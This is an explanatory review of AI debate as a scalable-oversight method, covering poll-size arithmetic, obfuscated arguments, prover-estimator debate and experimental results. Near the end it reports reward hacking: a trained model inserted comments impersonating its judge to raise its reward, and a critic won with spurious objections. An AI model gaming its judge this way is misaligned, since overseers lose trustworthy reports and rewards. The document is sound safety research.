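The judge needs so many answers because the poll has to be far more precise than an ordinary opinion poll. With the published constants, Alice wins the challenge in the caffeine example if the share of people who agree with her is within 1/(4d), or 1/600, of 3/4. That means between 74.83% and 75.17%. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

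The researcher could instead have people carry out the plan directly. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of the same work, this takes at most T human judgements, which is 6,000 for the caffeine plan. A challenged debate could therefore need more than 3,000 times as many. Debate is guaranteed to need fewer judgements only when T exceeds about 20 million for K = 1, or two billion for K = 10.

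The verdict is also right only 60% of the time in the worst case. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explains that this number only needs to exceed 1/2, since people can repeat the debate and take a majority vote. But reaching 99% takes about 130 debates, and each may involve a poll. Starting with a more reliable plan takes fewer debates. If the plan gives the right answer 99% of the time, the same proof shows that one debate is right at least 92% of the time.

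In the proof, an honest debater also needs samples, and estimates the probability at each step from R = 192·d²·ln(100T) predicted answers. For the caffeine plan with K = 1, this is about 57 million predictions per question, or 3.4 × 10¹¹ in total. R is larger than r because a debater's estimates have to be accurate at every step, while the judge examines only one step. A language model might avoid the sampling by stating a probability directly.

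Either way, the honest debater's estimate has to be within 1/(8d) of the truth, or 1/1,200 (0.08 percentage points). More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's prediction of human answers, but they don't correct that prediction if it is wrong. The theorem avoids this difficulty because its debaters have access to the same human answers as the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with approximately correct predictions would be enough.

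### How much of the constant is necessary

The figure of 19.9 million comes from putting K = 1 into Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula, and they don't give it themselves. They chose their constants to make the proof simple, and reworking the arithmetic of the same proof gives much smaller numbers.

The easiest improvement is a tighter bound on the chance that a poll is far off. The paper bounds this chance by 2e^(−s²N/3) for an error of s or more in the share from a poll of N people. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, lowers the bound to 2e^(−2s²N). This change alone cuts the required poll to a sixth of its size, or 3.3 million people.

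Dividing up the permitted error differently saves more judgements. When the correct answer is no, the plan answers yes at most 1/3 of the time, and the proof must show that the debate answers yes at most 2/5 of the time. This leaves 1/15 for all the errors that the debate adds. The published constants split this into 1/150 for small lies that go unchallenged and 9/150 for bad luck in the polls and the debaters' estimates.

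Dividing it that way makes the poll larger than it needs to be. Halving the allowance for unchallenged lies quadruples the poll, while making bad luck ten times rarer enlarges it by only 50%. If unchallenged lies get 1/17 and each kind of bad luck has a probability of 1/500 instead of 1/50, the total is still below 1/15. Then d is 17, and the poll needs 32·d²·ln 1,000 people, or about 64,000. The debate is still right at least 3/5 of the time.

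The authors also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, and they advise readers unsure about the constants to trust it over the paper. It proves that the protocol reaches the right verdict with the required probability, though it differs from the paper in a few details, such as taking the random numbers from an outside source. With its default settings, the judge makes at most about 106,000·K² queries. The judge has to distinguish an honest error of up to 1/(100K) from an error of 2/(100K), and may be wrong 1% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes ln 200 · (200K)²/2 answers, which is also about 106,000·K².

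All of these versions allow for a plan that is right only two thirds of the time. If the plan is right 99% of the time, the unchallenged lies can shift its result by up to 1/3 and the debate will still be right about 65% of the time. Then d is 3, and the poll needs about 2,000 people.

| Version of the proof, for K = 1 | People polled after a challenge | Time at a minute each | Error allowed to an honest debater |
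|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants | 19.9 million | 166 working years | 0.08 points |
| Published constants with Hoeffding's inequality | 3.3 million | 28 working years | 0.08 points |
| Lean formalization | 106,000 | 11 working months | 1 point |
| Error divided differently | 64,000 | 6 working months | 0.7 points |
| Error divided differently, plan right 99% of the time | 2,000 | 33 hours | 4 points |

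The last column, in percentage points, may matter more than the size of the poll. It is far more plausible that a debater could predict the share of people who would call a study flawed to within 4 points than to within 0.08. More accurate predictions would also allow a smaller poll. If honest debaters could predict the share to within 1/1,700, or 0.06 points, the fourth row would need a poll of only about 4,500 people, because the judge could be less strict with Bob and Alice near the boundary.

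Even if a debate about the caffeine plan needed 2,000 human judgements, it would save two thirds of the 6,000 otherwise needed. The saving is larger for longer plans, because the poll stays the same size.

### What a poll can't avoid

When people are divided and the lie is small, the judge needs a precise poll whatever constants are chosen. The share of yes-answers among N randomly chosen people typically differs from the true share by up to 1/(2√N). To detect an error of size e, the judge therefore needs about 1/e² answers, which is 10,000 for an error of one percentage point and a million for a tenth of a point. A lie of size e on every question can change the plan's result by K·e, so the judge has to detect errors of a size proportional to 1/K, which is where the K² in the theorem comes from.

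Many disputes would be easier to settle. If Alice says 75% and the truth is 25%, the majority of 15 answers shows who is right about 98% of the time. If she says 95% and everyone in fact agrees, 90 answers without a dissent would have only a 1% chance of occurring if she were right. A judge could poll people one at a time and stop once the result was clear, so only the closest disputes would need the full number.

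The 1/e² rule also assumes that each answer comes from a new random person in a very large population. For questions about research methods, there may not be 64,000 qualified people to ask. The researcher could instead appoint a panel of 100 experts and define each human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen member. If the members answer consistently, asking all 100 gives the exact share, so a challenge never needs more than 100 judgements, whatever K is. The guarantee is then about what this panel would conclude, which may be all the researcher wants.

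She could go further and decide in advance which member answers each question. Every question would then have a definite answer, and cross-examination would settle the debate with a single judgement. But Alice would have to predict all 6,000 individual answers correctly, because Bob could win by pointing to any error. Predicting that about three quarters of a panel will call a study flawed is much easier than predicting which members will.

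### Plans with low sensitivity

The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so designing plans with a small K helps. But K has a lower limit if different human answers could reverse the verdict. The probability of a yes then has to move from above 2/3 to below 1/3, or the other way, while people's answer probabilities change by at most 1. So K is greater than 1/3, and with the published constants a poll would still need at least 2.3 million people.

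The sensitivity of a plan can depend on the facts it is meant to find out. Suppose a plan asks 6,000 people the same question and goes with the majority. If nine in ten agree, it takes a large shift in their opinions to change the result, and K is about 2.4. If they are almost evenly split, K is about 62 and grows like the square root of the number of people. In that case K² is proportional to T, so a debate saves nothing at any size.

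The caffeine plan has the same problem. Including or excluding a few doubtful studies hardly matters if the evidence is overwhelming, but a few exclusions could reverse a pooled result that is close to the threshold for a positive finding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't estimate K for this plan, and the researcher couldn't easily do so before seeing the studies.

The paper's opening example is harder still. It involves using a language model to draft a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages and passes only if readers approve every one. A good contract always passes if readers never reject a good passage, but it passes only 37% of the time if they reject one good passage in 10,000. K is therefore about 10,000, and K² is about 100 million, far more than the 10,000 judgements needed to have people read the whole contract.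 Theorem 6.2 can save human judgements only when K is well below the square root of T.

The plan can avoid this by using the majority verdict of 101 readers on each passage instead of relying on one reader. A few stray rejections then don't change the verdict, and K falls from about 10,000 to about 3 if readers are unanimous about each passage, or about 4 if nine in ten agree. Carrying out this plan directly would take about a million human judgements. In a debate, the debaters predict the readers' answers, so the extra readers require only more computation. With K = 4 and a plan that is almost always right, the retuned proof needs about 32,000 human judgements after a challenge. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest making a task robust by asking several people or rephrasing the question.

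Repetition doesn't help when readers are evenly divided on a passage. The plan then has no stable answer, and wouldn't have one even if people carried it out directly.

### Predictors in place of people

Developers rarely ask people about each output of a model during training. They collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rest. If a reward model replaced the people in the poll, it could feasibly give 19.9 million answers, or output a probability directly. Developers would need people only to train and test the reward model, which could then judge many debates.

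The weakness of this approach is that K applies to the largest error on any question. Testing a reward model on 10,000 randomly chosen questions gives a good estimate of its average error, but training debaters to win rewards them for finding the questions on which it is most wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a judge of this kind is likely to be flawed, and leave open whether debate still works if the judge answers some questions wrongly.

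The paper also proposes using people only during training. After deployment, the debaters still debate, but without human polls, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The total number of human judgements is the number of challenged training debates times the size of each poll. For 1,000 challenged debates, that is about 20 billion judgements with the published constants and two million with the poll of 2,000.

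Under this arrangement, the researcher can get an answer about caffeine without anyone judging any studies. She then has to trust that training has taught Alice to carry out plans like hers honestly and Bob to object when Alice doesn't.

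## How much computation the debaters need

In the debates about caffeine and the server routine, an honest debater can find a lie by redoing all the work, but not when the argument is too long to write out. An AI system may reach a conclusion by a short computation that people can't follow, while a version they could judge step by step would be far longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the longer version can have polynomial length and still be infeasible to produce. Doubly-efficient debate requires the whole argument to be written out, so it can't help here. The debaters have to explore the argument one branch at a time, and whoever picks the branch needs to know where the flaw is.

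### A lie that neither debater can locate

Suppose N is the product of two large primes, and the question is whether N is prime. Both debaters can quickly find out that it isn't. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Finding the factors is much harder, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers.

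Alice argues that N is prime anyway. She claims that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and Bob has to dispute one of these claims. He knows that one is false. If he could always tell which, the debate would lead him to the factor, so he would have a fast method of factoring. Otherwise he has to guess, and after one wrong guess every remaining claim is true and Alice wins. The smaller factor of an 896-bit number can have 448 bits, so the debate takes about 448 rounds, and Bob's chance of guessing correctly in all of them is about 1 in 2⁴⁴⁸.

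Alice doesn't know the factor either. Her strategy takes almost no computation, while Bob would have to factor N to refute it. Arguments like hers, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, are called *obfuscated arguments*. They don't contradict the theorem about debate and PSPACE, because the debaters in that theorem have unlimited computing power and could factor N.

### Obfuscation in debates between people

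In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how the problem arose in debates between people. The debaters argued about physics questions on topics such as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters first tried simpler tactics, such as evading questions or using ambiguous words and choosing their meaning later. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to counter these tactics but found no such fix for obfuscated arguments, which they could construct for every physics question they had been studying.

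The procedure starts with an answer that the debater has to defend. The debater looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, and defends each of these claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

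A version in formal logic shows how well this can hide a flaw. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it's the second, and otherwise it's the first. Alice can split each claim again with another statement of unknown truth, and exactly one of the resulting four claims is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million claims, and any of them could be the false one.

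The judge can't reject every long argument in which every part matters, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement at the bottom of these arguments was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Almost every step the judge checks in an obfuscated argument is correct, as every step is in an honest one.

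Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument then has to be small compared with the computation available, or robust enough that a few flaws could not overturn it. When the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can decide only problems in the complexity class MA, instead of all of PSPACE. MA is a version of NP in which the judge can use random numbers to check the certificate.

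The evidence from these debates is informal, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. Barnes later said, in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that the recipe might not work for arbitrary claims. Barnes and Christiano also didn't expect the factoring example to defeat a debate, because Bob could explain that factors are notoriously hard to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence that N is prime.

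### When a hard number becomes easy

Whether an argument is obfuscated depends on what the debaters can compute. If N has 64 bits, Bob can try all the possible factors up to 2³², about four billion, in seconds. The belief that factoring is infeasible is about how the computation required grows with the size of N. Nobody has proved it, and people keep factoring particular numbers.

Two of these numbers were factored in September 2026. Both come from a list of challenge numbers that the company RSA Security published to test the strength of its encryption. The record since 2020 had been RSA-250, which has 829 bits. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, estimated in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 would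 take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250.

On 19 September Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number, RSA-896, with Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both 135-digit factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors and didn't need a new algorithm.

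Before that, Alice could have used an obfuscated argument to claim that RSA-896 is prime. Now Bob can copy the factors from Weis's page and pick the correct half in every round. The work needed for factoring still grows at the same rate, and an obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 would still work. By the standard estimate for the number field sieve, the fastest published method for large numbers on ordinary computers, factoring RSA-2048 takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Scaling up from Weis's computation gives about a trillion GPU-years. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the lower-order terms in the growth rate.

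A new algorithm could make much larger numbers easy to factor too. Rumours of one spread in November 2026, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation that any AI company had a polynomial-time method. That same month, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Now It Can Be Told* that an AI had discovered a fast quantum algorithm for other problems, whose assumed hardness several new encryption schemes rely on. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but the constants are apparently too large for practical use. An obfuscated argument based on one of these problems would therefore still work against any debater in the near future, even though the problem is no longer asymptotically hard.

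### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives Bob a different task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she can't reliably do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

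In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states a probability that the answer is yes, and a random draw with this probability gives a yes or a no. Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also gives q subclaims that together settle the claim.
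3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a fixed procedure works out whether the claim would hold in that case. If Bob's new probabilities don't fit his earlier one, Alice gains on average by naming the direction of his error correctly, and loses by naming it wrongly.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to debate next, and Bob's probability for it carries over. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for d rounds.
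5. A person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between this judgement and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the direction correctly.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

Suppose that Alice's claim is false because one of its ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two. She picks a subclaim. If she said that 90% was too low and a person judged the subclaim now, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average gain of zero. Her average gain would also be zero if she said that 90%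 was too high.

Bob has to know about as much as Alice for this to work. In the online discussion of the protocol, Irving explained that both debaters are meant to use the same heuristics, as copies of the same or similar models would. A much stronger Alice could know where the flaw was and exploit Bob's uncertainty.

### The error in the first version

In the first preprint, from June 2025, the wrong probability carried over from one round to the next. Bob gave his probability for each subclaim, which Alice could challenge, but this probability was conditional on the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims, and those answers could be false.

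The factoring example shows why this fails. Alice divides the range that contains the smaller factor into two halves and claims that neither half contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and both debaters consider each equally likely to be the false one. Suppose the draw makes the first claim false. Bob then has to give the second a 100% probability of being true, because he knows that only one is false. But the draw was like a coin toss, so half the time the second claim is actually false. Alice can safely say that Bob's probability is too high, because a probability of 100% can't be too low. She gains half a point on average by lying.

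Bob could avoid this loss by giving each claim a 50% chance regardless of the draw. Then both claims would be true a quarter of the time, so his probabilities would imply a 25% chance that N is prime. That contradicts what he said at the start, and Alice could profit from the contradiction.

In the corrected version, the probability that carries over doesn't depend on the draw. Bob says that exactly one of the two claims is false and that each has a 50% chance of being true. These statements are consistent with each other and with his view that N is composite, so Alice has nothing to exploit.

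The correction also changed the assumption about honest arguments. The first version assumed that errors about subclaims caused a smaller error about the claim they supported. This can't hold in general for the probabilities that now carry over, because Bob can make his errors coincide. If ten subclaims are all true, he can say there is a 1% chance that all ten are false. His probability for each subclaim is then off by one percentage point, and so is his probability for the main claim.

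### Stability

The stability ρ measures how strongly such errors can affect the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of the claim by at most ρ·e, however Bob combines them. The table gives the smallest possible ρ for some arguments with ten subclaims, all true.

| The claim holds if | ρ |
|---|---|
| all ten subclaims are true | 10 |
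| at least eight are true | 3.3 |
| at least seven are true | 2.5 |
| at least six are true | 2 |
| at least one is true | 1 |

In the second row, for example, Bob has to make at least three of the ten subclaims false to overturn the claim. If he makes three false with 30% probability, spreading the errors evenly over the ten, each subclaim's probability is off by only nine points. The error in the claim's probability is 10/3 times the error in each subclaim's.

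Stability protects an honest Alice. Suppose ρ is 4, the correct answer is yes and Bob gives it a probability of only 60%. Alice then loses 40% of her initial reward. Bob's probabilities for her subclaims must fit his 60%, so at least one of them is off by ten points or more. Alice knows which subclaims are true, so she picks the one on which he is most wrong. Bob's error can shrink to a quarter of its size in each round, but the stakes quadruple, so he can't avoid the penalty. By the end he has lost at least four times as much as he gained at the start.

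A dishonest Alice can't gain from unstable arguments, because the guarantee against her doesn't require stability. But if every argument for a true answer is unstable, an honest Alice may score no higher than a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes debate less useful but not less safe.

In a debate about code, for example, Alice would need to supply enough tests that the code is probably correct even if Bob doubts each individual test. More generally, she can make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

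Some arguments can't be structured as votes. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, so an argument that divides a proof into q parts has ρ = q. In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute also expects most practical arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, Alice might first have to spell out what a vague question means, and a mistake there could invalidate the rest of her argument.

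### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1 covers problems in which both yes- and no-answers have proofs that a computer can check with the help of human judgements. It has two parts:

- *Completeness.* If an honest Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- *Soundness.* For every strategy that Alice might use and every η > 0, there is an estimator of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that keeps her average payoff below a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where a is the share of questions she answers correctly.

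The size of an estimator is the number of gates in a circuit that computes its probabilities, and each gate may call Alice's model. The average in the second part is over a distribution of questions, so the estimator may do badly on any particular question.

The allowance η has to be small compared with the honest payoff, because otherwise lying could yield an equally high payoff. Theorem 6.2 sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε is a chosen level of error. If training reaches a point where Bob responds almost as well as possible to Alice and she can't improve much by changing her strategy, the share of questions she answers wrongly is less than 5ε. This assumes she has stable arguments she can defend for all but a share ε of the questions.

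### The training signal

A developer has to know how many debates it takes for training to reward honesty. Suppose an argument has q = 10 subclaims per claim and d = 6 levels, and so a million claims at the bottom. Its stability is ρ = 4, slightly worse than that of an argument in which eight of ten subclaims are enough.

If Bob picks subclaims at random in an ordinary debate, he finds a single flaw about once in every q^d debates, or once in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate needs about ρ^d debates before training gets a useful signal, which is 4,096 here, or about 244 times fewer. The advantage disappears if every subclaim has to be true, because ρ is then 10 and ρ^d is also a million.

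These counts leave out the hidden constant and the noise in the payoffs. An honest Alice earns at least 1/4⁷, or 1/16,384, per debate, but a single human judgement at the end can move her payoff by up to one point. If Bob is completely unsure about the last claim and Alice always bets against his probability, her payoff typically varies by half a point. Averaging this noise down to 1/16,384 takes about 67 million debates. If the argument has a single hidden flaw and Bob spreads his doubt evenly over the subclaims, the payoffs vary much less, so about 700 debates are enough. The figure of 4,096 is plausible for well-hidden flaws but too low when Bob is completely unsure about the last claim.

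Bob also has to keep up with Alice during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that her rewards come from debates against an opponent who has already adapted to her.

### Where the estimator's size comes from

The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by adjusting them repeatedly. They start with every combination of true and false subclaims equally likely. Whenever some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth by an average of δ or more, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. A standard result about gradient descent, the method of making many small adjustments, implies that this takes at most about 2^q/δ² adjustments. Bob's circuit applies them one after another.

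For the argument with a million bottom-level claims, suppose the question has n = 10,000 bits and ε is 0.02. This value of ε allows Alice to be wrong up to 10% of the time. Then η is 0.02/16,384, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

| Factor | Reason for it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q·n | one test of Bob's probabilities takes about this many steps | 100,000 |
| 2^(3q) | there are 2^q combinations of subclaims, which affect the number of adjustments, the work for each adjustment and the length of Bob's output | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
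| d² | Alice can gain a little in every round, so each round needs greater precision | 36 |
| 1/η² | Bob's errors must be small compared with Alice's honest payoff | 6.7 × 10¹¹ |
| d | Bob needs an estimator in every round | 6 |

If the hidden constant is 1, the product is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ calls to Alice's model for one debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the formula but not this figure. At a billion calls a second, the debate would take about 490 billion years. Checking all million claims at the bottom would take only about a million calls if each claim needs one.

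Including the hidden constant wouldn't help, because the constants visible in the proof would multiply the result by about 40. But the formula counts every gate as a possible call to the model, and most gates don't make one. A test with about q·n steps calls the model only about q times. Counting only these calls removes the factor n and leaves about 1.6 × 10²⁴, which is still far too many.

The bound grows with the depth d roughly like ρ^(2d), while the number of bottom-level claims grows like q^d. As arguments get longer, the estimator can therefore come to need less computation than checking everything only if ρ² is less than q. With ten subclaims, ρ has to be below about 3.16. The table keeps q, n and ε the same, uses the original formula, and counts every gate as a call.

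| ρ | ρ^d, the debates needed for a signal at depth 6 | Calls per debate at depth 6 | Depth at which the bound falls below full checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 22 |
| 2 | 64 | 9.5 × 10²³ | 59 |
| 3 | 729 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 584 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | never |

For ρ = 2, the crossover comes at a depth of 59, where the argument has 10⁵⁹ bottom-level claims, almost a billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Leaving out the gates that don't call the model lowers the crossover only to a depth of 48.

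Using more subclaims per claim doesn't solve the problem either. A majority vote over 100 subclaims also has a ρ of about 2, and only three levels are needed to reach a million bottom-level claims. But 2^(3q) is then 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Why a trained estimator could need less

These figures are upper bounds, so an estimator of this size is enough, but a smaller one might also be enough. The proof also gives no practical way to build the estimator, because each adjustment depends on the true answers to the subclaims, which the debate is meant to determine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the procedure only to show that a suitable circuit exists.

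In practice, developers would train a model to be Bob. They could ask it directly for the probability of each subclaim instead of listing all 1,024 combinations. A well-calibrated model might do this with a few calls, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. If a better proof removed the factors 2^(3q) and 1/η² and counted only calls to the model, the remaining factors for the example would come to q·d³, or 2,160 calls per debate. That would take far less computation than checking a million claims.

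The UK AI Security Institute lists removing each factor, or proving it necessary, as an open problem. It attributes one factor of 2^q to the first preprint's definition of stability and asks whether a better definition exists. It also suspects that a general procedure for finding the estimator takes exponential time, and asks for natural assumptions under which polynomial time would be enough. Without such a result, a developer can't tell from the theorem whether training will find a good estimator, even if a small one exists.

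## What has been measured in debates actually run

Researchers have run debates with people and with language models since 2018. Most measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict with and without a debate, and a few recorded the resources the debates used.

In some of these experiments, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, so they can help just by quoting it. In others, the judge sees everything but is less capable than the debaters. The reviewer of the server routine is in this second position, because the reviewer has the code but can't easily tell whether it is safe. A gain that comes from hidden text shows that debaters bring out useful evidence, but not that a judge can settle a dispute about something too difficult for the judge alone.

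### Experiments up to 2024

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that received only six of an image's 784 pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters with access to the whole image, one of them honest, took turns choosing them. With four pixels, the accuracies were 48.2% and 85.2%.

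Several later experiments used questions about short stories of a few thousand words, and the judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. The results varied, as the review in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) shows. In 2022 Parrish and co-authors found that one or two turns of debate between people didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and co-authors had more success with longer debates between people. In 2024 Khan and co-authors used language models as debaters, and human judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to win such debates, which improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

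The gains mostly disappeared when no text was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and co-authors tried a wider range of tasks and found that, without hidden text, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge, a weaker model, to answer alone. Rein had models debate about code in front of people who couldn't program, and the results were mostly negative.

Many of these studies compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy is easy to beat. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an AI judge that sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. A more informative comparison is between the same judge's verdicts with and without a debate.

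Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also object to using judge accuracy as a measure. A judge who believed whatever an AI system said would be very accurate as long as the system was truthful, but would provide no oversight. They instead measure how much better a debater scores by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Debate did best on this measure among the methods they tested.

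### Human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them. Only the debaters received the scientific sources.

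Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a consultant, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so the debates took about 82 hours of people's time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave the debaters no hidden text. The questions covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question paired a true statement with a false one, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them in three turns of at most 100 words. A judge read up to 600 words, which takes two or three minutes. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while consultancy had no significant effect.

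This is evidence that debate can help people when no text is hidden from them, but the final accuracy is low. The judges started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. A debate that left these judges guessing at random would also have raised their accuracy, to 50%. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The evidence that the judges changed their minds in the right direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended up better than chance.

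The judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence after a debate were correct three quarters of the time, but they made up only 28% of all verdicts.

If judges made mistakes independently, a majority vote would reach 99% accuracy with about 230 judges as accurate as those in Carro and colleagues' experiment, or about 29 as accurate as those in Rahman and colleagues'. At 11 minutes per session, 29 judges would spend over five hours in total on one claim. But judges who read the same misleading argument are likely to make the same mistake, so the real numbers would be higher, and for some questions no number of judges would be enough.

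Carro and colleagues tried voting in small groups. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, judges discussed the debate for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer, and the discussion made almost no difference.

### Models as judges

In training, a model would probably judge most debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate doesn't reliably help model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven models did not do significantly better than panels of three.

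Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct.

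They tested five pairs of models. In three, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than with the proposer alone, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, gained 14 points. It solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while its debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%, so the gain came from a real gap in ability.

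In the other two pairs, the critic had no measurable effect. These critics were no better than their judges at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judges became less careful when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, and found that it had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% of cases with one. In the rest, it tended to summarise what the debaters had said. The explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairs, but developers can test both conditions before they rely on a judge.

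### Training debaters

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in mathematics competitions. The same model played Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A smaller model, which didn't change during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. It read the problem, the solution and the critique, but not the debaters' private reasoning. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

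When Alice was trained without Bob, she learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%, which was only slightly higher than the 72.6% peak without him. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

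The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points. If nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop.

Debate worked only with a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. Without one, Bob wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues point out that such limits also keep Bob from explaining subtle errors. In the same year, Wells and co-authors trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice became more accurate in that experiment, but that Bob learned to win with spurious objections.

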